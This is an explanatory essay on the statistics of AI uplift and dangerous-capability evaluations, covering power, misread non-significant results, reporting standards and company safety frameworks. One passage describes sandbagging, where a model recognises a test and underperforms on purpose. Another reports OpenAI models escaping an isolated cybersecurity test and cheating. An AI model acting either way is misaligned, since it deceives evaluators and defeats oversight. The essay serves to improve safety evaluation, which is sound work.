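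*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, no longer had a positive result on deliberately planted defects after correcting for clustering. In a paired comparison with eight independent cases, one system must win at least six and lose none to get a two-sided p-value below 0.05. If its true win rate is 60% and it ties the rest, eight cases give 32% power, and reaching 80% power takes 12 cases.

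Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also let small increases accumulate. If each version's success rate may be up to 6 points higher than the last, five releases could add 30 points without failing a test. Developers can avoid this by comparing every version with a fixed reference model, or by setting a limit on the success rate itself.

### What the upper limit leaves out

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. The calculations above are consistent with this because they only put an upper bound on a model's success rate with particular prompts, tools and tasks. More trials tighten that bound but don't extend it to other conditions.

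**Weak elicitation.** Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools or extra training. With poor elicitation, a capable model can fail every time. Lakens describes the same problem in psychology, where an incompetent experimenter can easily find no effect, and only an independent replication will satisfy a sceptic.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how much good elicitation strengthens the evidence from a failed attempt. Suppose a red team would get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts that draws harmful output 0.1% of the time from a dangerous model, and half as often from an acceptable one, it takes about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. A team that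 succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate. Evaluators can test their methods on models they know have the capability and report how often they found it.

**Deliberate underperformance.** A model may recognise a test and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such a model could hide abilities that appear after release. If the model decides once to fail every task, all 299 failures share one cause and count as a single observation. This is the clustering problem with a correlation of 1 across all tasks, and adding tasks or runs would not solve it.

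**Unrepresentative tasks.** A limit of 1% applies only to tasks like those in the test. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) studies when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. The usual limits apply when the tasks are a random sample from a defined set. Dangerous-capability tests are seldom random samples, because experts write the tasks they can think of and can safely score. A model might fail all of these tasks and still help someone cause the same harm by a route that none of them covers.

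**Later tools.** People who obtain a model can add search, specialised software or further training after the evaluation. Conditions can also change during the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how OpenAI models escaped an isolated cybersecurity test in July 2026, reached the internet and found information that helped them cheat. A limit calculated for a model without internet access would not have applied to those runs. CSIS also cites a May 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every few months. A limit for one model therefore can't replace a test of its successor, and evaluators may need to retest the same model when better tools for it appear.

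## How well evaluators and their readers understand these statistics

No published study appears to have tested AI evaluators, safety researchers or policymakers on p-values or confidence intervals. The November 2026 review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covers 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including psychologists, doctors, pharmacists, journal editors and statisticians. None of the groups it lists works on AI evaluation or policy. The evidence about evaluators is therefore indirect, but it gives little reason to expect them to do much better than the groups studied, because professional statisticians make many of the same mistakes as the others.

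### Quizzes in which every statement is false

In 1986 Michael Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists the result of a simple experiment (t = 2.7, p = 0.01) and asked them to mark six statements about it as true or false. None of the six follows from the result. Two said that the result absolutely disproved the null hypothesis or absolutely proved the experimental one, and two said that it gave the probability of one hypothesis or the other. The fifth said that the researcher now knew the chance of being wrong in rejecting the null, and the sixth said that 99% of repetitions would be significant. Between 60% and 86% of the psychologists accepted each of three statements, and very few marked all six as false.

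Haller and Krauss gave the same statements to 113 people in German psychology departments in 2002, and told them that several or none might be correct. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, recount the results:

| Group | People | Rejected all six statements |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 44 | 0 |
| Staff who did not teach statistics | 39 | 4 |
| Staff who taught statistics | 30 | 6 |

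The statistics teachers did somewhat better than their colleagues, but Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.21, so the groups are too small to tell whether teaching the subject helps.

People misread confidence intervals just as badly. In 2014 Hoekstra and colleagues told nearly 600 Dutch students and researchers that a professor had found a 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. They asked them to accept or reject six statements that they considered false, such as that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying in that range. About 2% of participants rejected all six. The first-year students, who had no training in statistical inference, and the researchers both accepted 3.5 of the statements on average.

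Many researchers also believe that if they repeated a study, the new average would fall inside the first study's 95% interval 95% of the time. The true figure is about 83%, because the repeat has its own chance error. The difference between two equally precise averages has a standard deviation √2 times the standard error of either one, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side covers only 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, standard deviations of that difference. An evaluator who doesn't know this may think a second uplift study contradicts the first when the two are compatible.

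Most quizzes ask about significant results. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond psychology*, also asked about non-significant ones, which matter more for safety. They recruited 1,479 students and researchers in China through popular science and statistics accounts on WeChat, and gave about half of them a result with p = 0.21. Of that group, 53% agreed that the result had "absolutely proved" the null hypothesis, as did 43% of those with degrees in mathematics or statistics. Respondents were also fairly confident in their answers, averaging above 3.8 out of 5 for every statement.

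### Faults in the questions

The 53% is probably too high, because the English translation of the questionnaire gives the null hypothesis as "no significant difference exists" between the groups. A respondent who took "significant" in its statistical sense could reasonably say that a p-value of 0.21 had established this. But loose wording can't explain most of the error. Lyu and colleagues also showed the same people an interval of −0.1 to 0.4 with a null hypothesis of "no difference", and 48% still said the experiment had proved there was no difference.

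Headline figures such as "89% made at least one mistake" depend heavily on how many statements the quiz contains. Someone with a 30% chance of accepting each false statement has an 88% chance of accepting at least one of six, if the answers are independent. A person who tossed a coin for each of the four statements in Lyu and colleagues' p-value quiz would have a 94% chance of accepting at least one. Among respondents, 92% accepted at least one when the result was significant and 86% when it was non-significant. These totals don't separate firm false beliefs from guesses, though the confidence ratings suggest that few people knew they were guessing.

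Some of the "false" statements may be true. One of Hoekstra and colleagues' six statements is that the professor's result lets people be "95% confident" that the interval contains the true mean. A critic quoted in *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals* argues that this is correct, and many courses teach students to say it. Lyu and colleagues concede that two more of the six are arguable, depending on what "probability" means. The 2026 review also found surveys whose official answer was wrong.

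Scoring can also hide differences that matter. Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel (2022), in *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*, asked Swedish doctoral students and members of two professional societies what a p-value of 0.024 shows about the null hypothesis:

| Answer | Doctoral students (75) | Statisticians and epidemiologists (64) |
|---|---|---|
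| It is proved untrue | 24% | 9% |
| It is improbable | 53% | 73% |
| Neither | 23% | 17% |

Only "neither" counted as correct. Few in either group answered both this question and a matching one about the alternative hypothesis correctly (11% of the students and 12.5% of the professionals), but the professionals were much less likely to claim proof. Calling the null "improbable" requires a prior as well as a p-value, but it is often a sensible conclusion given an ordinary prior and a well-run study. For an evaluator, that mistake is much less dangerous than thinking a single test has settled the matter.

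Only about 15% of the roughly 900 people invited answered these questions. People interested in statistics were probably more likely to reply, and if so, the true error rates are higher.

### Overlooking a difference in plain sight

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, told published researchers about an experiment in which one group of cancer patients lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis and the other lived 7.5 months. They asked which group had lived longer on average, "speaking only of the subjects who took part". The first group had, whatever the p-value, but the researchers were much more likely to say so when the p-value was below 0.05. When it was above 0.05, many said that the averages were no different or that no one could tell. Statisticians made the same mistake in later work, though less often.

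One objection is that McShane and Gal's question is a trick, because including a p-value leads readers to think they should use it. McShane and Gal reply that this is their point, because researchers have learned to see every result in terms of its statistical significance. The objection is somewhat weaker for uplift studies, because a p-value nearly always accompanies the result, so readers get the same cue.

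The answer to a second question is more debatable. The question is whether a new patient is more likely to recover with drug A than with drug B, given that 52% of the patients who took A recovered, compared with 44% of those who took B. McShane and Gal count "yes" as correct even when the p-value is 0.26. With no earlier information about the drugs, the probability that A is better is about 1 minus half the two-sided p-value, or 87%. Someone who answers "it cannot be determined" may want more certainty than that.

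The third question avoids this problem by asking which drug the researcher would recommend. Nothing favours drug B, so A is the sensible choice at any p-value. When the p-value was above 0.05, researchers did much better on this question than on the second, although the threshold still affected their answers. Evaluators might also read a weak result more sensibly if someone asked them what to do about a model instead of whether it has an effect.

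Undergraduates without statistical training were less likely to make these errors because they hadn't learned to treat 0.05 as a significance threshold, according to a passage of the paper quoted in the blog post *a weapon of math destruction* (2017).

### From quiz answers to published conclusions

None of this research links a person's quiz score to the mistakes in that person's published work. Authors have more time than quiz-takers, and they have colleagues who may catch an error. But they also have reasons to want a clear conclusion, and editors may push them towards one, as happened with the septic shock trial described earlier.

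Some experiments use tasks closer to real work. Coulson and colleagues showed 330 published researchers two studies with compatible results, only one of which was significant, and asked whether the studies agreed. Among those who saw confidence intervals, 95% of the researchers who interpreted them without mentioning significance said the results were similar, compared with 40% of those who mentioned it. Kühberger and colleagues told 214 psychology students only whether a result was significant and asked them to guess the size of the effect. The students guessed large effects for significant results and negligible ones for non-significant results. A policymaker who reads only "no significant uplift" may likewise assume that the uplift was negligible.

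The error is also common in print. Researchers at Oxford, Manchester and Arkansas recently warned in *PNAS* against treating non-significant results as proof of no effect. The University of Oxford says about 50% of research papers and conference presentations do this, attributing the figure to unnamed sources. The warning mainly concerns the life and natural sciences, so the figure can't be applied to AI evaluations.

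Published uplift reports are the most direct evidence about evaluators, and they show that evaluators can know how to interpret a non-significant result and still overstate it. Mouton and colleagues were careful about their non-significant results in one place and made a more sweeping claim in another, as did Cartagena and Teixeira. Both teams would probably have passed a quiz on interpreting such results, so in this respect quizzes may understate the problem. People often make the mistake when they condense a careful analysis into one sentence.

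Other evaluators see the danger. Vaccaro and colleagues want equivalence tests to replace claims of "no significant difference", and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a Los Alamos paper, argues for dropping formal testing altogether. But people who write about statistical method are unlikely to be typical of the field.

### AI models at the 0.05 threshold

Many researchers now use AI models to summarise papers and analyse data, so how well the models interpret statistics matters too. In August and September 2024, McShane, Gal and Duhachek asked 12 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models the same three questions. They asked each version of a question 100 times at each of ten p-values, including 0.049 and 0.051, which provide practically the same evidence.

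The models did worst on the question about a new patient's recovery. Every version of ChatGPT favoured drug A far more often when the p-value was 0.049 than when it was 0.051. Asked for its reasons, GPT-4o answered that 0.049 was evidence of a difference and that 0.051 was not enough evidence. Three of the five ChatGPT versions did well on the question about which drug to recommend, which fits the human results.

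The answers to the survival question were the most worrying for safety work. In 1,566 of 3,000 trials without the phrase "speaking only of the subjects who took part", Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the groups were no different, although their averages were 8.2 and 7.5 months. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same answer in 770 trials and GPT-4o in 110. Adding the phrase improved most models' answers, although it had made little difference to human researchers' answers.

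Contrary to their expectations, McShane and colleagues found that quoting the American Statistical Association's principles in the prompt did not help and arguably made some models perform worse. They suggest that a warning about p-values may draw more attention to p-values.

The design has two weaknesses. First, the prompts told the models to answer only with the letter of an option, so most of them had no chance to reason first. Second, there were only three questions, two of them about the same drugs, and running a question 100 times measures only how a model answers that question. The researchers partly addressed the first weakness by adding o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. Its answers to both drug questions also differed depending on whether the p-value was above or below 0.05.

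The newest model in the study is o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025. Far more capable models have since replaced it, and we can't tell from these results whether they still make the mistake. McShane speculates in Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) that newer models may do worse because they imitate people more closely. Results from one reasoning model are weak evidence for that, and better reasoning could just as easily remove the error.

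An earlier test is even less informative about current systems. In *Are ChatGPT and Copilot Reliable for Health Education on Statistical Testing?*, Rovetta and Mansournia asked two chatbots in early 2024 to explain p-values and intervals, and criticised the replies line by line. Some of the criticisms are fair, such as the point that ChatGPT mixed two incompatible theories of testing. Others would also apply to most textbooks, such as the objection to saying that a confidence interval accounts for sampling variability.

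A team that uses a model to draft its reports can run its own check by asking the model to summarize several invented studies, each in two versions that differ only in whether the p-value is 0.049 or 0.051. With 100 independent summaries at each value, the check would have about 80% power to detect a fall in the share of accurate summaries from 90% to 75%.

### How readers retold the uplift studies

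Forum posts about the RAND and OpenAI reports had headings saying that each "finds no effect". This can mean that a study did not detect an effect, which is true of both reports' main tests, or that it showed there was none, which neither study could do. It helps to check whether a statement would be true for every effect in the confidence interval. "No effect" fails this check for RAND, whose interval ran from −1.2 to +0.8 points on a nine-point scale.

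The post about OpenAI's study described the RAND report as indicating that models "have no effect on people's ability to make bioweapons". This treats a non-significant result as a finding of zero effect, and a result about written plans as a result about making weapons.

The same post made a subtler mistake about OpenAI's own result. Its author saw that the study was too small to detect small effects, but concluded that it "shows that models currently don't have a strong effect". If OpenAI's footnote about total accuracy refers to the experts, their gain was at least 0.47 standard deviations, because a smaller gain would not have been statistically significant with 25 people per arm. In that case, the one-sided 95% upper limit is at least 0.95 standard deviations, so the study did not rule out a very strong effect.

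After a reader pointed to Marcus's criticism, the author added a note saying that a method like the t-test would have given significant results. But OpenAI had used t-tests, and Marcus had objected to the correction for multiple comparisons, so the note replaced one error with another. Another reader noticed that experts with only the internet did not seem to do notably better than students. Someone replied that expert knowledge therefore "isn't actually helpful" for the task, so no one needed to worry about models supplying it. The reply also listed other explanations, including that the study might measure expertise badly.

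The post about the RAND report included caveats that its heading left out. The post's author wanted to publicise a "negative result", but quoted the warning that differences between teams probably mattered more than access to a chatbot, and noted that one of the two models often refused to answer.

Readers of the 153-person trial had more information, because the paper included intervals and results for each task. One forum post reported the completion rates, the p-value, the better results on individual tasks and the credible interval. It also warned that "not much novice uplift" and "not much risk" are different claims. But it also said that untrained undergraduates "still can't do virus production", although 23 of the 153 novices had succeeded at that task. An automatically generated summary below the post included the p-value of 0.759 but left out the individual task results and the credible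 interval, both of which favoured the models.

Some shorthand about this trial is fair and some is not:

| Statement | Reading |
|---|---|
| People with models were no more likely to finish the core tasks in this trial | Fair: it describes what happened (4 of 77 against 5 of 76) |
| Models like these add less than 10 points to such novices' chance of finishing | Fair: the upper limit is below 10 points |
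| The trial found no effect | Ambiguous: readers may take it as proof of zero |
| Models don't help novices in the lab | Misreading: the trial could not rule out a doubling, and most individual tasks favoured the models |

Other retellings make results sound more alarming than they are, such as Walsh's overly broad account of OpenAI's footnote. A handful of retellings is too few to show which kind of error is more common. These retellings came from people who follow AI safety closely, though, and most readers of a news headline know less about the subject.

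### Whether other formats help

Reporting confidence intervals instead of p-values seems to reduce the most dangerous misreading, which is to take a non-significant result to mean "no effect". In Fidler's studies of Australian students, 39% made this mistake when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. But in Lyu and colleagues' survey, nearly half of respondents thought that an interval including zero had proved the null hypothesis.

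Coulson and colleagues' experiment suggests a reason for the difference. An interval helps people who look at the range of effects, but many check only whether it includes zero, which amounts to a significance test. Those who ignored significance may also have understood statistics better to begin with, so how they read the interval may not fully explain the contrast between 95% and 40%. In a smaller experiment with 66 doctoral students, intervals led to fewer errors overall than p-values, but a sharp drop in confidence at the threshold was more common.

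Probabilities change decisions much more. Suzuki (2021), in *Which Type of Statistical Uncertainty Helps Evidence-Based Policymaking?*, asked 517 people in Ireland to imagine that they were policymakers deciding on a new bus line. It would add 1% to spending on public transport and was estimated to cut traffic jams by 1% to 15%. Each person saw one of four descriptions of the uncertainty, in mathematically matching pairs:

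| | Less uncertain | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Significance and p-value | Significant, p = 2%: 82% would adopt | Not significant, p = 25%: 39% would adopt |
| Probability that the estimate is correct | 95%: 91% would adopt | 68%: 83% would adopt |

Extra uncertainty cut support by 43 points with the significance wording and by about 7 with the probability wording. The drops differ by about 35 points (95% interval roughly 22 to 49), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

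Suzuki concludes that people saw uncertainty more clearly as a matter of degree when they were given a probability. This is plausible but not certain, because the question had no right answer, and people who barely reacted when the probability fell from 95% to 68% might have been paying too little attention to it. The 68% is also an odd figure to give, because it is the chance that the true reduction in traffic jams lies between 1% and 15%, which leaves out a 16% chance of an even larger reduction. The chance that the bus line reduces jams at all is about 87%.

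Suzuki told the significance group that a p-value under 5% conventionally counts as evidence for the expected effect. He found very weak evidence that the significance label affected people who had never studied statistics more than those who had. McShane and Gal found the reverse among undergraduates who got no such explanation. A report that carefully explains the 5% threshold to officials may therefore teach them to rely on the label, which it should discourage.

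Brookings' *Moving beyond p-values to help school districts make smarter decisions* describes a similar experiment by the research company Mathematica. Participants chose whether a school district should switch to new teaching software, whose users had scored 10.31 points higher on average. With one description, they saw a 95% interval of −19.01 to 39.65 and read that the analyst could not reject the hypothesis of equal effects. With the other, they read that there was a 77% chance the software improved achievement and a 23% chance it reduced it. They chose to switch 31% of the time with the first description and 64% with the second.

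The first description also included the language of significance testing, so the study did not isolate the effect of showing intervals rather than probabilities. The participants were a convenience sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the researchers had chosen a case in which they thought switching was right. The result still shows that presentation alone can change a decision, but people may switch more often without understanding the statistics better.

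There is less evidence that equivalence tests, which the *PNAS* paper promotes with a free online calculator, communicate results well. None of the experiments in the 2026 review tested how readers interpret them. A reader told that a model is "equivalent" to the internet may forget the margin as easily as other readers forget the interval.

Probabilities could make reports of uplift studies easier to follow, but evaluators must choose which ones to report, and that choice changes the message. For the 153-person trial, the counts of people who finished the core tasks, combined with a nearly flat prior, give a little over a one-in-three chance that the AI models helped at all. A statistical model that pools the five tasks gives about an 85% chance that they help on a typical task and about a 13% chance that they at least double the success rate. A developer could accurately quote any one of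 these figures, and most readers would have no way of knowing about the others.

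## What a report should disclose and how a decision should use it

Many of the misreadings described so far began when a report or its summary left out something, such as an interval, a count or the results for individual tasks. Medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago and agreed on a list of what every trial report should contain. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's remark that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". It has 30 items and a diagram of how many people joined each arm, dropped out and finished.

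A review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, found that journals endorsing the checklist reported 25 of 27 items more completely than other journals did. As Hopewell and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the checklist caused the difference. Careful journals may be more likely to endorse it.

### Which item prevents which misreading

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines. They draw on CONSORT and similar standards and add items such as recording the exact model version and checking whether controls used AI. Nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies better. The table combines the guidelines with the CONSORT items that matter most for uplift studies.

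| What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| The registered plan, with one primary outcome and the smallest effect of concern | Taking the best of many results, or a margin chosen afterwards, for a planned finding |
| Every later change to the plan, with the reason | Taking an analysis chosen after seeing the data for the original one |
| Whether the study was meant to find an effect, rule one out or explore | Taking a failure to find uplift as proof that there is none |
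| What the control arm was allowed to use, and what it did use | Taking a small gap between two groups that both had AI as a sign of a harmless model |
| The model's version, settings and safeguards | Taking a chatbot's refusals for a lack of ability |
| How many people each arm started with, lost and included in each analysis | Taking a result among people who kept attending for a result among everyone |
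| Counts, effect sizes and intervals | Taking "not significant" to mean zero |
| Who paid, and who could block publication | Assuming that an alarming result would have appeared too |

The guidelines recommend stating in the abstract what a study was meant to show, which takes only a phrase. Such a phrase in RAND's report would have given readers a reason to doubt the claim about a "capability frontier".

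Some medical reporting items need translating for uplift studies. CONSORT's item on "concomitant care" covers any other treatment that patients received during a drug trial. The equivalent in an uplift study is any other AI that participants used, including AI summaries in search results.

Reports of large studies also omit details. Gupta and colleagues say in their main text that they tried to balance their groups for experience with language models, but they don't say there whether they assigned people at random. If they didn't randomize, the groups may have differed from the start, and the usual tests and confidence intervals don't account for that.

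The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. The researcher names the participants, the task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its interval, the comparison and the study period, then adds that any wider claim needs more evidence. To fit this template, a researcher would have to narrow a claim like "chatbots don't help novices in the lab" considerably.

Their advice on labels is less useful for safety work. They recommend calling evidence "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or non-significant. These labels grade the evidence that an effect exists, but none describes evidence that an effect is small. A researcher with a p-value of 0.3 and a wide interval would have no label to use and might fall back on "no effect".

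### Sixteen practitioners on what goes wrong

Paskov and colleagues wanted to learn about problems that published studies leave out. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 16 of the 53 experts they had approached, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Two people independently sorted each transcript into themes. The experts had run or were running uplift studies in fields from biosecurity to law. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials and seven concerned worst-case misuse.

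Many of the experts were referred to the researchers by other experts, and only one worked at an AI company. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

**Changing models.** One expert noticed that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants in the model arm on the same day, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some of them have the update, the model arm is no longer getting a single treatment. The experts want developers to guarantee a fixed, labelled version for the length of a study, which researchers can't arrange on their own.

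**Shifting baselines.** Ordinary tools keep improving, so participants in a 2026 control arm can do more than those in a 2023 one. If each study gives its control arm that year's tools, every new model may seem to add little while people's total ability to cause harm keeps growing. One expert called this a "boiling frog" problem. A report should state its reference point, and comparisons over time should keep that point fixed.

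Leakage between arms can lower the measured uplift. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it, an uplift of 15 points. If 30% of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as anyone else, that arm's success rate rises to 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 9.5%. The measured uplift falls to 10.5 points, and the risk ratio falls from 4 to 2.1.

The experts suggested network blocks, locked-down laptops and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Some would then exclude those who cheated. But struggling participants may be more likely to cheat, so excluding cheaters could make the control arm look more capable than it was. The guidelines recommend keeping everyone in the main analysis and adding an adjusted estimate. In the example, dividing the measured uplift by the difference in AI use between the arms (10.5/0.7) gives 15 points again. Researchers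 can only make this adjustment if they know how many controls used AI.

An expert at an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used a chatbot, and more among the same people after six months of practice. Another expert distinguished how well people use a model today from how well they will use it a few years after its release. A study measures current use, but a release decision often depends on later use. Researchers can help by reporting participants' experience with AI and, if the study is about skilled users, by training them.

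Experts also warned that a study can follow only a few of the routes to a harmful outcome.

### Security and disclosure

One of the interviewed experts complained that model cards often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. These details seem unlikely to help an attacker. An attacker could clearly use other material, such as successful protocols, the prompts that got past a model's safeguards and the exact points at which people failed.

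The most informative studies are often the hardest to publish. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that, for tests of a model alone, the case for keeping a test private gets stronger the more closely the test matches a real threat. Sharing the test with outside auditors, along with a detailed account of the method, helps only partly, because most researchers still can't check the result.

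An uplift study can keep its hazardous material private and still publish most of what a reader needs to judge the statistics:

- the number of people and successes in each arm
- effect sizes with intervals
- the analysis plan, with hazardous details of the task removed
- every deviation from that plan
- the time allowed, the participants' background and the tools in each arm
- what the researchers withheld, and whether the reason was security or business.

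Although a count such as 7 of 60 contains no instructions, an attacker could use it to choose a model. A developer may therefore have good reason to delay publishing it until safeguards are in place. A breakdown by step is more sensitive because it shows where a model helps most. Evaluators could give the breakdown to auditors and publish only the overall result.

Developers can also preregister a hazardous study without making the plan public. They could file the full plan with a trusted body, such as the registry Vaccaro and colleagues propose, which national AI safety institutes would run, and publish only the date and a short description. A simpler method is to publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, which later lets an auditor confirm that nobody has changed it. But a developer could publish fingerprints of several plans and later reveal only the plan that suited the result, so having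 an outside body record every plan is safer.

The guidelines also tie the strength of a causal claim to how much others can verify. Their levels run from disclosing what was done, to sharing data and materials, to independent verification, and each is supposed to build on the one before. Hazardous studies may have to skip sharing and go straight from disclosure to verification. This seems acceptable if the verifier can publish a critical conclusion.

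Outside evaluators often have no guarantee that they can report without interference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on whether they commit to this, and all twelve got zero. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can secure the right to publish, but a small research group that depends on a developer for access may be unable to insist on one.

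Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and aims to have outside experts review them. Its examples of redactions cover training methods and the organisations it works with, and neither is a reason to withhold a count or an interval.

### How company frameworks and laws define too much uplift

A reader with a full report still needs to know how much uplift is too much. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. "Material uplift" doesn't meet this standard, because one evaluator may take it to mean a doubling and another a gain of 20 points.

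Such vague wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve companies' published frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

Some companies put numbers on the harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures for misuse were more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion. But none of the twelve companies combined severity with a probability it would accept. Without that probability, an evaluator can't work back from the harm to a smallest effect of concern.

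These scores describe written commitments, not what companies do, and some frameworks have changed since. SaferAI, which produced the review, also helped write G42's framework, which came third. But the lack of numbers is easy to check and doesn't depend much on the reviewers' scoring.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, still gives no figure for uplift. Its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons depends on the phrase "significantly help". "Significantly" is an unfortunate choice because a reader could take it to mean statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the programmes of moderately resourced states, also without a figure.

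The same policy is much more exact about automated AI research, where one test is whether AI progress has become twice as fast for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This has some justification, because tests quickly become outdated, and Anthropic's 2025 fivefold threshold proved impossible to reach in the trial it was meant for. But a policy can stay general if each study's plan defines "significantly help" numerically before the results are in. Anthropic also recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, and a non-significant result from a small trial can't support such an argument.

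The law makes these documents matter more. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, according to Paskov and colleagues.

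A law that requires a company to follow its own framework can be no more precise than that framework. Suppose a company promises to act on "meaningful uplift" and its trial gives an interval from −4 to +18 points. If the framework doesn't define how much uplift is meaningful, or how sure the company has to be, a regulator will struggle to show that the company broke its promise. According to the SaferAI review, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of SB 53.

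### From a result to a release

Amazon's study is a rare public example of a result that led to a decision. After the model exceeded the thresholds for material uplift in the radiological domain, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. It then repeated the tests, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Fixing the rule in advance was good practice, but the rule is lenient towards the model. The model counts as exceeding the threshold on a measure only if the observed gain is significant and at least 10% of the scale in both of the study's comparisons. If the true gain were exactly 10% in each, each estimate would fall short about half the time. If the errors were also independent, the model would count as exceeding the threshold in at most a quarter of studies. A more cautious rule would restrict the model unless the upper end of the interval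 for each gain was below 10%. This matters most for the retest, because a model's true gain may be above the threshold even if one study doesn't show it.

The plan should also specify what the developer will do if the result is inconclusive, as it often is in small studies. The developer could release the model with safeguards, run a larger trial or wait. If nobody decides this beforehand, people who want to release the model can treat "we found nothing" as permission. SecureBio warns that people may conclude there is no risk when the study's design could not have detected it.

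Uplift results also go out of date, and reassuring ones do so faster. If a model gives dangerous uplift, a more capable successor probably does too, but finding no dangerous uplift in one model is little evidence that the next gives none. Running a new trial for every release would cost too much. SecureBio estimates that a well-powered uplift study costs millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for developing a test of a model alone.

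It suggests using the chat logs from a trial to connect the two. Researchers would find where the model misled people, then test later models on those points. If differences between models on these tests match their differences in uplift, the tests could serve as a cheap warning sign between trials. Establishing that match would take several trials with different models, and few exist. Until then, a better score on these questions is a good reason to run another trial, but it can't show how much uplift has grown.

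### One result, written up badly and well

Suppose a developer runs a trial with 120 novices. Sixty have only the internet, and 3 of them complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. The other 60 also have the model, and 7 of them succeed. Before the trial, the developer set its smallest effect of concern at 10 percentage points. A bad report might read:

> The model provided no significant uplift (p = 0.32). Participants with access performed no better than those using the internet alone. We conclude that the model does not materially increase risk.

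The p-value is correct for a two-sided test, but the next sentence is false, because more than twice as many people succeeded with the model as without it. The conclusion doesn't follow either, and "materially" has no number attached. A reader can't discover any of this without the counts.

A good report takes more space:

> Seven of 60 novices with the internet and the model completed the task (12%), compared with 3 of 60 with the internet only (5%). The estimated uplift is 7 percentage points (95% interval −4 to +18), and the risk ratio is 2.3 (0.7 to 8.0). The preregistered one-sided Fisher's test gives p = 0.16. Before the trial, the developer set 10 points as the smallest uplift that would change its decision. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 16 points, so a larger uplift is unlikely, but the trial does not rule out an uplift of 10 points or of zero. If the model raised the success rate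 from 5% to 15%, a trial of this size would give a significant result only about 48% of the time. These figures apply to novices who had four weeks and used this version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and do not cover more skilled people, other tasks or later models. The analysis included all 120 participants and followed the registered plan. The trial does not show that the uplift is acceptably small, so the developer will keep its safeguards in place.

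The decision to keep the safeguards doesn't require a significant result. If the baseline is set to fit the data best in each case, these counts are about twice as probable with an uplift of 10 points as with none. Someone who considered only those two possibilities and thought the uplift 20% likely before the trial should now think it about 33% likely. That is far above the 5% at which a developer should act if a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

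Most readers will see only a one-sentence summary of the results, so the developer should write that sentence itself. It could write, "Seven of 60 novices succeeded with the model and 3 of 60 succeeded without it, but the trial was too small to rule out an uplift large enough to matter."
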